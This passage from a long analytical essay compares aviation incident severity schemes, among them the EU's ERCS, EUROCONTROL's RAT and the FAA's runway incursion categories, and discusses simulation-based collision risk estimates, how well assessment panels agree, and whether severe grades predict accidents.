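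Leaving ERCS values out of the indicator is reasonable for judging providers. A controller who misses a conflict between two small aircraft has made the same mistake as one who misses a conflict between two airliners. If the indicator used ERCS values, a provider's figures could improve because its worst errors happened to involve smaller aircraft.

But the choice also keeps the performance scheme and the ERCS separate. The scheme uses the ground class, which can't be converted directly to an ERCS score, while the ERCS needs the overall class. The Commission cited the performance scheme as a reason for starting the ERCS in January 2021, yet an event can still count fully in one and hardly at all in the other. The scheme's indicators described here cover 2020 to 2024, but RAT grades probably still decide which events count in the current period, 2025 to 2029, unless the Commission has since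 changed the indicators.

### Should authorities rate the accident that did not happen?

Authorities receive far more reports than they can investigate closely. EASA alone received 11,144 in 2023, covering 6,852 events. The EU aims to direct its resources towards higher risks, according to guidance printed in EASA's *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022). A near collision between airliners could have killed hundreds of people, while one between two single-seat gliders could have killed two. If both came equally close, an authority with time for only one should normally investigate the airliners.

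The ERCS can also compare very different kinds of events that might have killed someone. Of the events that EASA recorded from 2014 to 2023, 26 percent involved no intended flight, such as a defect that a mechanic found during maintenance. Such a case has no closest distance to measure, and neither the RAT's points for separation nor the FAA's runway categories apply. Assessors can put a cracked wing part and a runway incursion on the same scale by asking which accident could have followed and what could still have prevented it.

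The UK Airprox Board's objection to speculating about worse outcomes is weaker against the ERCS, because assessors look up the consequences in a table. If they disagree about whether an airliner would have hit a vehicle or left the runway, their letters will differ (X or S), but the values will differ only by a factor of two. Assessors can still dispute the wording, because the "worst" accident and the "likely" one may not be the same. If a slow-moving airliner nearly clips another's wing on a runway, the collision would probably have killed nobody, but the size rule, read literally, makes the event an X.

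The digit is the more serious weakness, because the regulation sets the barrier weights without deriving them from accident data. Warning systems have a weight of 3 and late recovery 1, but nobody has to show that alarms prevent three times as many collisions, or that a sum of 7 means a chance a thousand times smaller than a sum of 2. The weights are also the same for every type of accident, although alarms matter more in some places than in others. Crews get no help from TCAS on a runway, and many small airports have no surface alarms. Assessors can mark an absent barrier as "not applicable", which correctly lowers the score, but they have to give full weight to any barrier that is present.

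These weights also determine whether the ERCS puts large potential accidents first, which is its main benefit. A last-second miss between two gliders is an M1, with a value of 10,000. Two airliners kept apart by an alarm, with late recovery and protections remaining, are an X3, with a value of 1,000, so the gliders rank higher. That ranking is right if the gliders were a hundred times as likely to collide, as the digits imply, but wrong if they were at most ten times as likely, because the airliners carried many more people.

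A careful authority could use the letter and the digit separately. The letter helps decide which events deserve attention and rests on facts that anyone can check, while the digit is a reasoned judgement about barriers. Multiplying them into one value makes totals easy to calculate, but it gives the digit, which is less certain, most of the influence.

The Commission's 2021 regulation requires each member state to report on its use of the ERCS by March 31, 2026, and every five years after that. EASA reviews these reports and must also regularly review the conversion rules. As of early December 2026, EASA does not appear to have published any findings. The most useful figure would be the share of red and yellow scores that would change colour if assessors reversed their assumptions about the barriers.

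## Does closest distance measure danger or chance?

The ERCS leaves out how close two aircraft came, but that distance counts heavily in the other schemes' grades. The distance depends partly on luck. If a pilot taxis onto a runway by mistake, how close another aircraft comes depends on whether one happens to be landing at that moment. In 2016, Stroeve and colleagues at the Netherlands Aerospace Centre and the FAA argued that the FAA's runway categories mostly reflect how events happened to turn out. They proposed instead estimating how likely each incursion was, when it began, to end in a collision.

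### Distances in each category

The researchers used the FAA's records for fiscal years 2008 to 2013, when the agency logged about 1,000 incursions a year. Of these, 0.6 percent were in Category A, 0.6 percent in B, 40 percent in C and 59 percent in D. The FAA did not use Category E in those years, because its assessors always settled on one of the other four.

To find the closest distances, the team read the short narrative that the FAA publishes for each incursion. They used all six years for the rare A and B events, and only fiscal year 2010 for C and D events. They left out one Category A event in which an aircraft hit a vehicle, because ICAO did not design its scale for accidents.

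| Category | Incursions measured | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | Mostly within 60 metres horizontally and 40 metres vertically |
| B | 40 | Mostly one aircraft flying over the other, up to 120 metres above it |
| C | 382 | Mostly 300 to 2,500 metres horizontally |
| D | 67 | Always more than 1,280 metres horizontally |

The 67 D events are those in which an aircraft was about to land. Another 492 of that year's 574 D events involved only one party, so they had no closest distance. The 1,280 metres is the edge of a band on the team's chart, not a natural threshold. Most of these cases were landings that a controller broke off more than a mile out.

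The distances are rough, and most are estimates that a controller, or sometimes a pilot, made by eye. If a narrative gave a range, such as 50 to 100 feet, the team used the lower figure. If it gave only the distance when a controller ordered a go-around, they used that, although the aircraft may have come closer before it climbed away. They noticed that some C narratives gave the distance while both parties were still on the ground instead of the closest distance, but they did not try to correct these.

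These errors hardly affect the broad pattern, since the gap between tens of metres and more than a kilometre is too large for poor eyesight to explain. The data show that assessors grade largely by distance, which is unsurprising because proximity is one of the official severity factors. They don't show whether assessors should grade this way.

### One mistake, three categories

The case against using distance rests on examples from the FAA's records. The pilot of a Luscombe, a small two-seat aircraft, entered a runway without clearance, apparently believing that the controller had allowed it. A landing Cessna passed about 50 feet above the Luscombe's nose, and the FAA rated the event an A. The pilot of a Piper made the same mistake when a light aircraft was less than a mile from landing. The controller sent that aircraft around at a quarter of a mile, and the FAA rated the event a C. Another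 pilot lined up and took off without clearance when nobody else was near, and the FAA rated that event a D.

An earlier version of the study, *A risk-based framework for assessment of runway incursion events* (Stroeve, van Doorn and colleagues, 2015), also describes a turboprop that lined up on the wrong runway in front of an approaching regional jet. The controller told the jet to go around when it was a mile out, and the event was also graded D. The researchers argue that any of the milder events could have been an A or a B if the landing aircraft had been closer. They suggest that the pilot who took off from the empty runway behaved most dangerously, since lining up and taking off each created a chance of conflict.

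A rough calculation with invented traffic figures shows how much chance can matter. Suppose a light aircraft lands every four minutes at 70 knots, and a pilot lines up by mistake at a random moment. Each arriving aircraft flies its last mile in about 45 seconds and its last quarter mile in about 11. There is then a 5 percent chance that an aircraft is within a quarter mile of the runway, and a 14 percent chance that the nearest is between a quarter mile and a mile away. The other 81 percent of the time, no arriving aircraft is within a mile, and the mistake would normally be graded D under the FAA's guidelines.

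The closest distance depends partly on what people do before and during a conflict, not only on chance. A pilot who knows that a runway lies ahead will usually look for landing traffic, and is less likely to pull out in front of an aircraft that is already close. In the Piper's case, the controller noticed the conflict and ended it with an instruction, while the narrative of the Luscombe's case includes no such instruction. EUROCONTROL's RAT is meant to separate these influences by scoring control as well as distance, but a runway category combines them into one letter.

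A statistical analysis of about 8,800 US incursions from 2001 to 2010 found that severity categories were related to the causes of incursions, which would be unlikely if the categories recorded only luck. Stroeve and colleagues themselves cite the analysis, by Biernbaum and Hagemann of the US transport department's Volpe Center. Incursions that controllers caused tended to be more severe, as did incursions during take-off compared with those during landing. The controller result may arise because a controller's error usually involves two aircraft from the start, whereas a lost pilot may wander onto an empty runway. Chance can largely determine a single grade even if averages over thousands of grades still carry information about causes.

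The researchers also object that the categories ignore why somebody entered the runway. In two of their examples, a Dash 8 crew and the pilot of a light Bellanca each correctly repeated an instruction to stop short of a runway, then crossed it anyway. The narratives don't include the reason. If the pilots had come to think they could cross, they knew they were on a runway and had reason to look for traffic. If they were lost and thought they were on a taxiway, they had much less reason to look. The FAA rated the Dash 8's crossing a B, because a regional jet passed 200 feet above it, and the Bellanca's a C.

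### Estimating the risk when the incursion begins

In Stroeve and colleagues' method, an assessor first matches the incursion to a scenario, using only what was true up to the moment the incursion began. Thirteen descriptors define the scenario, including the types and sizes of the parties, what each was doing, who entered the runway wrongly, the visibility, and what the pilot or driver meant to do. Their combinations give 169 main scenarios, each with up to 243 variants. The team tested 232 US incursions from Categories A, B and C, and all but three fitted a scenario. The exceptions involved two helicopters, a balloon and a low approach.

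About 31 percent of the incursions fitted between two and four scenarios, most often because nobody had recorded what the pilot or driver intended. The researchers treated each possible scenario as equally likely for these incursions. They calculated each scenario's frequency by dividing its number of incursions by the number of take-offs and landings.

Estimating how often a scenario ends in a collision is the hard part, because the centre's database contained only eight US accidents due to runway incursions from 1998 to 2011, far too few to divide among so many scenarios. The team therefore simulated each scenario millions of times on a computer, as Stroeve (2016) explains in *Runway Collision Risk*. The program models how the aircraft accelerate and brake, what the pilots and controller notice and when, and how well the radios and surveillance work. Reaction times, errors and equipment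 failures vary randomly from run to run.

The timing of the incursion also varies, so the other aircraft is far away in some runs and almost at the intruder's position in others. The share of runs that end in a collision therefore averages over this timing, which is what separated the Luscombe's A grade from the Piper's C.

Another model estimates the severity of each simulated collision from the parts of the aircraft that overlap and the change in kinetic energy. A wingtip touching a tail does less harm than one fuselage striking another. The analyst then multiplies the frequency of each scenario by its probability of collision and can compare the result with a safety target.

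### How much the conditions change the estimate

The table gives some of the team's results for a small aircraft that wrongly enters the runway near its start while a large aircraft is landing. The holding distance is the distance from the runway's centreline to the line where the small aircraft should have stopped.

| Visibility | Holding distance | Collision probability if the pilots think they may line up | Collision probability if the pilots think they are on a taxiway |
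|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 46 m | 0.003 | 0.031 |
| Good | 76 m | 0.000083 | 0.018 |
| Good | 122 m | 0.000001 | 0.006 |
| Reduced | 76 m | 0.0043 | 0.020 |
| Severely reduced | 76 m | 0.057 | 0.037 |

For pilots who think they may line up, the probability ranges from one in a million to about one in 18. A longer holding distance helps pilots who are watching the runway most, because it gives everyone more time and they can use it. Pilots who don't know they are entering a runway have a higher risk in nearly every variant. At 76 metres in good visibility, their risk is more than 200 times as high.

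That difference comes from an assumption that pilots who know they are on a runway watch for traffic more carefully. But in severely reduced visibility, the pilots who line up knowingly have the higher risk. The researchers do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that careful watching helps little in thick fog, and an aircraft that lines up stays on the runway, while one that taxis across soon leaves it.

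The estimates for the actual incursions look very different from the FAA's categories:

| Incursion | FAA category | Estimated probability of collision |
|---|---|---|
| Luscombe lines up, and a Cessna passes 50 feet above | A | 0.00003 |
| Dash 8 crosses, and a regional jet passes 200 feet above | B | 0.006 |
| Piper lines up, and the landing aircraft goes around at a quarter of a mile | C | 0.0000066 |
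| Bellanca crosses, and the landing aircraft goes around at a quarter of a mile | C | 0.0036 |
| Lost Cessna pilot enters a runway, and the landing aircraft goes around at a mile | D | 0.0024 |

The lost Cessna pilot's incident, graded D, has 80 times the estimated risk of the Luscombe's, graded A. The Piper scores lowest partly because it entered near the middle of the runway, where the landing aircraft would have reached it later.

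Simulation can also show when a safeguard reduces risk. Stroeve describes a scenario in which lost pilots cross a runway in front of an aircraft taking off. In good visibility, the estimated risk is about one collision in 5,000 take-offs. An alarm for the controller barely changes it, because the pilots usually see each other before the controller can warn them. Adding alarms in both cockpits cuts the risk by a factor of 2.8. In reduced visibility, the risk without alarms rises to about one in 200. The controller's alarm then cuts it by a factor of 3.8, and the full set of alarms by a factor of 31. The ERCS gives warning systems the same weight regardless of visibility.

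The team also added up the risk from ten main scenarios and got about 1.4 collisions per 100 million take-offs and landings. Most of that risk came from two scenarios, in which pilots taxi onto a runway they mistake for a taxiway or a closed runway while another aircraft takes off or lands. An authority that accepted this result would focus on keeping pilots from getting lost, for example with clearer signs and simpler layouts, a priority it could not have identified from counts of A and B events.

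### Can anyone check the probabilities?

The model's rate would give about ten collisions from 1998 to 2011, compared with eight accidents in the centre's database. This rough comparison assumes that traffic stayed constant at about 50 million take-offs and landings a year, or about 700 million over the 14 years. The yearly figure comes from about 1,000 incursions a year at the study's average of 2 per 100,000 take-offs and landings.

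The agreement is encouraging but weak evidence. The ten scenarios cover only about a ninth of all incursions, and the accidents may include kinds outside them. Eight accidents are also compatible with a true rate half or twice as high. Above all, a correct total would not show that the model ranks the scenarios correctly, and an authority would use the ranking to decide what to fix.

Accidents are too rare to test the ranking. A probability of 0.000083 means one collision in about 12,000 incursions of that kind, and the United States records fewer than 2,000 incursions of all kinds a year. The estimate for lost pilots in the same conditions, 0.018, would be easier to test, but testing it would still take hundreds of similar incursions in which investigators knew what the pilots were thinking.

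The estimated risk also depends on the choice of model. Stroeve compared two assessments of the same runway scenario. One used event sequence diagrams, which follow an incursion through a series of safeguards that each succeed or fail, and the other used simulation. The diagrams gave a considerably lower risk. Stroeve attributes this to the diagrams leaving out how the pilots, the controller and the alarm affect one another, which is a reasonable criticism. But Stroeve helped to develop the simulation, and there are too few real collisions to show which estimate was more accurate.

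Missing facts can also greatly change the estimate. Suppose a narrative omits whether the pilots in the 76-metre, good-visibility case thought they could line up or were on a taxiway. Treating the two as equally likely gives ½ × 0.000083 + ½ × 0.018, or about 0.009. This estimate is more than 100 times too high if the pilots thought they could line up, and half what it should be if they thought they were on a taxiway. The Dash 8 and Bellanca estimates depend on the same kind of guess, so their high places in the table partly reflect missing information.

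A distance is much easier to check than a simulated probability. Anyone with the surveillance recording and an airport diagram can measure it, and a pilot can use the same evidence to dispute it. To dispute a simulated probability, the pilot would have to challenge assumptions about how often people look out of the window. But distance has this advantage only where recordings exist. The FAA lists 44 airports with one of its two main surface surveillance systems, out of roughly 520 with control towers. Elsewhere, the distance may be only a controller's estimate from the tower.

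Simulation is also expensive, so the researchers would use expert judgement or simpler models for scenarios that do not justify building one. All the probabilities they present are for conflicts between a taxiing aircraft and one landing or taking off. They had not yet tried to match category D events to scenarios, although D was the largest category and they thought authorities were neglecting its lessons.

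Stroeve and colleagues would still use the distances. They propose testing the simulation against records of how incursions developed, including when people noticed the conflict and how the distance changed. This may be the best use of distance data. If the model predicted far fewer 50-foot misses than pilots experience, its estimates of collisions would be hard to trust. The team left the question of which data to collect to later research.

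### What regulators did with the proposal

The FAA paid for the research but does not appear to have adopted it, and no one seems to have published a rebuttal. Werfelman's *Re-Evaluating* (2016) describes the study at length in the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine without quoting any critics.

In October 2019 the FAA made the Surface Safety Metric its main measure of runway safety. The metric covers more than incursions, including collisions on taxiways and aircraft that run off the runway. It weights each event by its outcome, such as damage, injuries or deaths, and the FAA says the weights reflect "proximity to a fatality". The study had instead recommended judging an event by how it began.

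The FAA accepted part of the criticism in its *National Runway Safety Plan 2021-2023*, writing that the number and severity of incursions "do not tell the full story". The plan describes ARIA, the FAA's automated system for finding risky encounters. For aircraft in flight, ARIA recalculates a score every 2.5 seconds for each pair within 8.33 nautical miles of each other, using their current distance, projected closest distance and rate of closure. The runway version uses vertical and lateral distance and speed.

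ARIA reduces the role of luck, because two aircraft on converging paths can score highly even if one turns away and the final gap is large. But it scores only encounters, so it would presumably miss the pilot who took off without clearance from an empty runway. Stroeve and colleagues' method was meant to treat that mistake the same way whether the runway was empty or busy.

Authorities do not always neglect minor incursions. The FAA's programme for rebuilding confusing airfield layouts chooses places by the number of incursions, and a category D incursion counts as much as a category A. According to Healey and colleagues, a location qualifies if it had at least three incursions in one calendar year or averaged at least one a year over the past ten. The programme's weakness is that it also counts a crew that misheard an instruction the same as a crew that was lost, although the simulations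 suggest that their risks can differ greatly.

Later work outside the FAA also aims to look beyond past outcomes. In its *Runway Incursion Risk and Resilience Assessment* (2025), the Flight Safety Foundation asks operational and safety staff to consider the risks specific to their aerodrome as well as its past incidents. It provides three tools, for reactive, proactive and predictive use.

According to AIN's *FAA Progressing on Runway Safety Recommendations* (2025), the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had no integrated approach to analysing incursion data across the agency, which limited its ability to spot emerging risks. Even without simulation, it would help to follow Stroeve and colleagues' recommendation that every report include the pilot's or driver's own account, so that analysts can tell who was lost and who had misunderstood an instruction.

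## Would another panel give the same grade?

Assessors grade an event by interpreting distances and witness accounts. If a second panel with the same file would often give a different grade, a rise in serious events might only reflect a change in the panel's membership. Authorities could test this by having separate panels grade the same events without conferring, but nobody appears to have published such a test for runway incursions, airproxes or losses of separation. The closest published evidence is a comparison of ICAO's runway calculator with the FAA's own ratings.

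### The calculator against the FAA's ratings

FAA/EUROCONTROL's *6th Seminar Papers* (2005) lists a paper by Kim Cardosi and Daniel Hannon on the calculator, which they helped develop. In the first validation, the developers found that the calculator's results matched the categories already assigned by the FAA's Office of Runway Safety for 67 percent of the incursions.

That figure is less impressive than it looks, because some matches happen by chance. The calculator chooses only among A, B and C, since a D incursion involves no conflict to rate. The FAA's 2001 review placed 737 incursions in those three categories, 65 percent of them in C. If the validation used a similar mix, someone who graded every incursion C would have matched almost as often as the calculator did.

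Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (*p* − *e*) ÷ (1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Two raters who assigned letters at random in the 2001 proportions would agree about 49 percent of the time. With an observed agreement of 67 percent, kappa would then be (0.67 − 0.49) ÷ (1 − 0.49), or about 0.35. This is only an illustration, because the real mix of grades may have been different.

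The developers traced the mismatches to a few kinds of event and recommended three changes to the calculator. It should count only unintended closeness, exclude cases in which a controller had knowingly directed two aircraft towards each other on the same runway, and rate an aircraft flying or landing over another as a B instead of a C. The mismatches came from differences in rules, so the developers could fix them by rewriting the program.

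The FAA judged the revised calculator valid and reliable in 2006 and began using it to check its panel's ratings. The agency does not appear to have published a new match rate. A higher rate would show that the calculator reproduced the FAA's ratings more closely, which is useful for consistency, but it would not show whether two FAA panels agree with each other.

### Other evidence on agreement

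*Validation of New Technology Using Legacy Metrics* (Joslin, 2014) reports the highest agreement, though on a different question. Two expert raters watched video reconstructions of nine pilot-caused incursions that the FAA had graded A or B, and judged whether a proposed cockpit warning system would have sounded an alert. They agreed that it would have in six cases and would not have in the other three.

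The raters had advantages that a severity panel often lacks. They answered a yes-or-no question by applying written rules, and the FAA had built the videos from precise surveillance data. There were also only nine events, and raters who agreed on just 72 percent of such events would still agree on all nine about one time in twenty. Even these raters complained about unclear definitions, above all of when an aircraft is "on the runway". Under the FAA's severity scheme, an aircraft is on the runway from the holding line, while the warning system uses the runway's shoulder.

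Joslin also describes an earlier study of the same warning system, in which Moertl and colleagues had three raters judge how much it would have reduced the severity of 24 serious incursions but published no measure of the raters' agreement.

*Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, a study of military air traffic control, is less encouraging. Controllers and human factors specialists sorted the causes of incidents using a standard classification, and both groups showed low consensus at the level of its categories. Causes are probably harder to classify than severity, which graders can base partly on the closest distance. But the controllability part of a RAT score requires similar judgements, such as whether a controller's plan was inadequate or only badly carried out.

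No study appears to have measured how well panels agree when using the RAT or the ERCS. The RAT's reliability factor reflects how complete the evidence was, not how well panels agree, so two panels could both report 100 percent reliability and still choose different classes.

Chang's rescoring of past events with new weights also doesn't show whether another panel would give the same grade, because the old and new scores both rely on the original panels' judgements. Like RAT panels, those panels left an item blank both when evidence was missing and when members could not agree, so a blank may mean either. An authority could measure disagreement with little extra work if it recorded the reason for each blank, or each member's view before the discussion.

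EUROCONTROL tried to reduce disagreement with its 2005 guidance, *Harmonisation of Safety Occurrence Severity and Risk Assessment*, which gave states criteria for making assessments less subjective and a collection of anonymised events that experts had already scored. *Risk Analysis Tool*, a working draft of the RAT guidance, estimates that an investigator needs about a day and a half to learn the tool fully. Training on shared examples should help, but measuring how much would require testing the trained investigators on new cases.

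Authorities may also disagree about which events to grade. EASA's *Comment-Response Document 2015-16* (2015) records that several commenters wanted to exclude events that had no consequences only because of circumstances such as light traffic. EASA refused because it wanted grades to reflect the risk and not just the outcome. Before that ruling, two careful providers could have reported different numbers of serious events because one of them had never graded such events.

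The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined runway safety in 2007. According to the Daily Herald, industry experts told the auditors that the FAA's definitions were so subjective that they knew of incidents the agency had classified differently. Their accounts concern individual cases and don't show how often this happened. GAO's *Aviation Runway and Ramp Safety* (2007) concluded that the FAA lacked reliable runway safety data and ways to ensure the data were complete, though the auditors considered the figures good enough to show trends in incursions.

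Any future test should report agreement on serious events separately. Suppose two panels each grade the same 1,000 incursions and each put 12 in A or B, roughly the share in the FAA's records, but choose entirely different ones. They agree that the other 976 were not serious, so their overall agreement is 97.6 percent, even though they agree on no serious event and kappa is about zero.

### Measured and estimated distances

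Panels can disagree because they judge the same facts differently or because they believe different facts. Recordings can settle much of the disagreement about the facts. The FAA's reconstruction videos combine airport surveillance with the agency's radar track records, so anyone can replay the encounter. But Joslin notes that the distances entered in the runway calculator have sometimes been a controller's visual impression of how close two aircraft came.

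An error of 100 feet can change the grade. Suppose one aircraft passes 150 feet above another on a runway and the controller estimates 250 feet. The FAA's guidelines expect a C when the vertical distance is at least 200 feet, so the grade would seem clear from the estimate. With the true figure, the panel would have to weigh the other factors and might well choose B. Two panels that relied on the controller's estimate could therefore give the same grade and both be wrong.

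Instruments have weaknesses too. In 2007 the Daily Herald reported GAO's finding that the ground radar at 34 of the busiest US airports worked poorly in heavy rain or snow, when tower controllers also have the most trouble seeing. The more advanced system, then in use at only eight airports, gave 41 false collision alerts at Atlanta in less than a year. A false alert is a reason to check the recording before relying on an alarm as evidence, though it does not necessarily mean that the recorded positions were wrong.

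The outcome of Administrator v. Round, a US enforcement case, depended on how far apart two aircraft had been. According to the law firm Shackelford, the pilot of a T-33 jet overtook a Mitsubishi MU-2 from underneath and pulled up very close in front of it. The FAA suspended the pilot's certificate for 120 days for careless flying and creating a collision hazard. The pilot argued that the aircraft had stayed more than 500 feet apart, which would put the event outside the distance limit in the FAA's definition of a near midair collision.

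An administrative law judge then had to decide whose account to believe, and found the pilot less credible, partly because the pilot had admitted to a similar manoeuvre in front of a police helicopter. On appeal, the National Transportation Safety Board criticised the judge for using the earlier incident this way, but concluded that the error had not harmed the pilot's case, and upheld the suspension.

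The Board also decided that it did not need to know how close the aircraft came. The 500-foot definition comes from a manual that is only advisory, while the regulation forbids flying close enough to create a collision hazard. The Board wrote that "it does not matter whether respondent came within 50 feet or 5,000 feet". Earlier decisions had also accepted an experienced pilot's evasive action as evidence of a hazard. Shackelford thought the Board would probably have deferred to the definition if the FAA had been the party relying on it.

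A panel grading severity cannot disregard the distance so easily. Under the FAA's old hazard classes, a gap of 50 feet would have made the event critical. At 5,000 feet, it would have counted as a near midair collision only if a crew had reported a hazard, and an inspector would probably have rated it "no hazard". Without a recording, the grade would have depended on the same judgement of credibility, by people who had not heard the witnesses cross-examined.

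### What assessors do when facts are missing

The schemes have different rules for events with poor evidence, and the rules affect the totals.

| Scheme | Rule when evidence is missing | Effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| FAA's 2001 runway review | Choose the more severe category; leave out reports with too little information | A and B totals are probably too high |
| Current runway categories | Assign E | Serious events with poor evidence drop out of A and B |
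| FAA near midair collisions | Unclassified, now E | Same |
| Airprox | Assign D | Same |
| RAT | Assign D if reliability is below 70 percent | Same, even if the known points already amount to an A |
| FAA's Risk Analysis Process | Reject the event below a threshold set by quality assurance staff | The event gets no result at all |
| ERCS | Assume that a barrier remained or failed | Nearly every event gets a grade, and some rest on guesses |

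Putting events with poor evidence in a separate class is the most honest approach, but readers have to check how large that class is. Of the near midair collisions reported in 2015, 16 percent were critical if none of the unclassified ones was, and 29 percent if all of them were. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, but the published classes are not enough to confirm this.

Assessors don't always use such a class when they have one. The FAA's runway team did not use Category E from 2008 to 2013. This gave the agency a complete series, but it meant the team treated an uncertain C like a well-documented one.

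A threshold only works if it is applied to the right evidence. Chang explains that the reliability score in the Risk Analysis Process averages two parts, one for severity and one for the likelihood of recurrence. A panel that could score only five of the nine severity sections, but all the recurrence sections, would reach (56 + 100) ÷ 2, or 78 percent. The RAT applies its threshold to severity alone, so it would not classify an event with 56 percent.

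None of these schemes appears to have assessors give the highest and lowest grades that the evidence allows. A range such as "B or C" would show readers the uncertainty without dropping the event from the data, and an authority could still report a minimum and maximum number of serious cases.

### The same letters in different schemes

Two panels that agreed on every fact could still use the same letter to mean different things. The ERCS column below covers only the letter, which describes the potential accident. A complete ERCS grade also includes a digit.

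| Letter | Runway incursions (ICAO, FAA) | Near midair collisions (FAA) | Airprox (UK) | RAT | ERCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Collision narrowly avoided | Critical | Serious risk of collision | Serious incident | No accident likely |
| B | Significant potential for collision | Potential | Safety may have been compromised | Major incident | Not used |
| C | Ample time or distance | Low potential | No risk of collision | Significant incident | Not used |
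| D | No immediate safety consequences | No potential | Not determined | Not determined | Not used |
| E | Evidence missing or contradictory | Unknown potential | Benign, normal safety standards | No safety effect | Injuries but no deaths |

A grade of D means a minor event on an American runway and an unresolved one in a British airprox report. E has at least four meanings, and in the ERCS it means little without the digit that follows it. SKYbrary's *Regulation 2020/2034 supplementing Regulation 376/2014 as regards risk classification scheme* gives an E9 a value of 0.000001 and an E0, in which the injuries actually happened, a value of 1,000.

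The letters confuse professionals too. When EASA consulted on the RAT in 2015, some commenters pointed out that its text used an "N" that matched no severity class, and EASA had to explain that the letter did not stand for one. European authorities also have names for their classes, such as "major incident" and "not determined". Publishing the names instead of the letters would prevent the most basic mistakes.

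Renaming the grades would not make them comparable, however, because the schemes give weight to different things. The two jets that passed 3.5 miles apart on parallel tracks without the controller noticing scored an A in the RAT. The UK Airprox Board would probably have given them a C, or an E, because they never came close. A table converting one scheme's letters to another's cannot correct this, because other RAT class A events would also be an A in Britain.

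Distance and time limits pose the same problem. The FAA's runway scheme sets a limit of one mile from the runway for an aircraft on approach, while the warning system that Joslin studied uses 35 seconds. An aircraft covers about 1.4 nautical miles in 35 seconds at 140 knots, and about 0.7 at 70 knots. A jet flying at 140 knots 1.2 miles out would therefore trigger an alert without counting as a party to the incursion, while a light aircraft flying at 70 knots 0.9 miles out would count without triggering an alert. An analyst needs the aircraft's speed to convert between the two limits.

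Three of Joslin's nine serious incursions would have produced no alert for other reasons. They involved a lone aircraft taking off from the wrong runway, a helicopter, and an aircraft that entered a runway after the one that flew over it had lifted off. If the FAA had judged the warning system by the number of A and B events, it would have counted some that the system could not prevent.

The safest way to combine records is to grade the events again from the original facts. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that Australian investigators did this for a comparison with American incursions. EUROCONTROL's *Composite Risk Index Methodology* similarly combines runway incursions, losses of separation, unauthorised entries into airspace and technical failures only after each event has a RAT severity. Regrading takes time and requires records that many old reports lack. It applies the same definitions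 to every event but does not remove differences between panels, so an apparent difference between two countries may still be partly due to their assessors.

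## Do more severe grades mean accidents are more likely?

Authorities watch Category A and B incursions because they assume these came closest to a crash. Testing that assumption directly would take many accidents, and the United States has had few, so most of the evidence is indirect. *Runway Incursion Severity Risk Analysis* (Biernbaum and Hagemann, 2012) found only seven runway collisions in nearly ten years of FAA records.

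### What went with a severe grade

The study covered 8,812 US incursions from January 2001 to September 2010. Of these, 132 were in Category A, 145 in B, 3,308 in C and 5,227 in D. The FAA had regraded the incursions that predated its change of definition, so all the grades follow one standard. Biernbaum and Hagemann combined the FAA's records with data on controllers, pilots, traffic, runway layouts and weather.

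They then looked for conditions that made a severe grade (A or B) more likely, and reported several of their results as odds ratios. The odds of a severe grade are the number of severe incursions divided by the number of others. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds double when the condition is present.

| Condition | Effect on severe grades |
|---|---|
| Controller's error, compared with a pilot's, driver's or pedestrian's | About 3 times as likely |
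| Take-off, compared with taxiing | 2.5 times as likely |
| Landing, compared with taxiing | 1.7 times as likely |
| Night, compared with day | Odds 83 percent higher |
| Weather good enough for visual flight | Odds 42 percent lower |
| Commercial carrier, among incursions with a conflict | About 60 percent less likely |
| Each additional runway intersection (controllers' errors only) | Odds about 26 percent higher |
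| Each additional runway (controllers' errors only) | Odds about 30 percent lower |

Some of these links may come partly from the grading rules. Assessors may raise a category because of poor visibility, so severe grades would be more common in bad weather even if bad weather caused no extra danger. A controller's workload is not a grading factor, so its effect is more informative. Among controllers' errors, handling five more aircraft raised the probability of an A grade by about 3 percentage points. The controller's age made no detectable difference.

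Controllers caused 14 percent of the incursions, but the odds of a collision were about 15 times as high for their errors as for other incursions. That ratio implies that controllers caused five of the seven collisions. With so few collisions, the estimate is very uncertain, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 77.

The type of incursion that more often received severe grades also more often ended in a collision. This is the study's best evidence that more severe grades go with a higher risk of an accident. The FAA counts collisions as Category A, which creates some link by definition, but only seven of the 277 severe events were collisions, too few to explain the result. However, the result compares broad types of incursion, so it does not show that an individual Category A incursion was more dangerous than an individual Category C one.

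### Is a D less severe than a C?

Biernbaum and Hagemann also tested whether the four categories behave like a single scale. They used an ordered model, which assumes that a condition has the same effect at every step between categories. If heavy traffic doubled the odds of getting at least a C, it should also double the odds of getting at least a B.

This test covered only incursions that controllers caused. The assumption failed in all four models that included D events. It passed in all five that left them out, but severe events were so rare that the test could easily have missed a real difference among A, B and C.

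A C usually differs from a D because another aircraft was nearby, which is more likely at a busy airport when someone makes a mistake. In the model of airport characteristics, an airport with 100 more take-offs and landings a day had about 18 percent lower odds of a D rather than a C. Traffic had no detectable effect on the odds of the two severe categories rather than a C.

Biernbaum and Hagemann objected that the same mistake, such as landing without clearance, gets a much milder grade when nobody else is near. They therefore suggested separate ratings for how risky the behaviour was and how likely a conflict was. Stroeve and colleagues later raised the same objection.

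The test checks whether conditions have the same effect at each step of the severity scale, not whether the steps are in the right order, so it does not show that D events are more dangerous than C events. The D category mixes serious mistakes that happened when nobody was near with trivial ones, such as stopping a foot past the line at an empty airport, which is probably less dangerous than most C events.

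Grades A and B may also differ from each other. In the models, a take-off nearly tripled the odds of an A rather than a C, but had no clear effect on the odds of a B. Biernbaum and Hagemann thought this might reflect how assessors define an A.

The letters also don't indicate how much worse one category is than the next. An analyst could number D through A as 1, 2, 3 and 4, or as 2, 3, 6 and 12, and according to the study either choice is arbitrary. When an authority averages its grades, the choice can change which group of incidents appears more severe. Under the first numbering, one A and three Ds average 1.75, less than the average of 2 for four Cs. Under the second, the A and three Ds average 4.5, and the Cs average only 3.

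### From nine severe events to thirteen

In August 2026, an FAA Safety Team notice reported that severe incursions had risen 44 percent in 2025, while the total had fallen by about 1 percent. The notice gave no count of severe events. Ryan calculated a count of 13 by applying the 44 percent increase to the nine A and B events the FAA had reported for fiscal 2024, and noted that the notice did not specify whether it used fiscal or calendar years.

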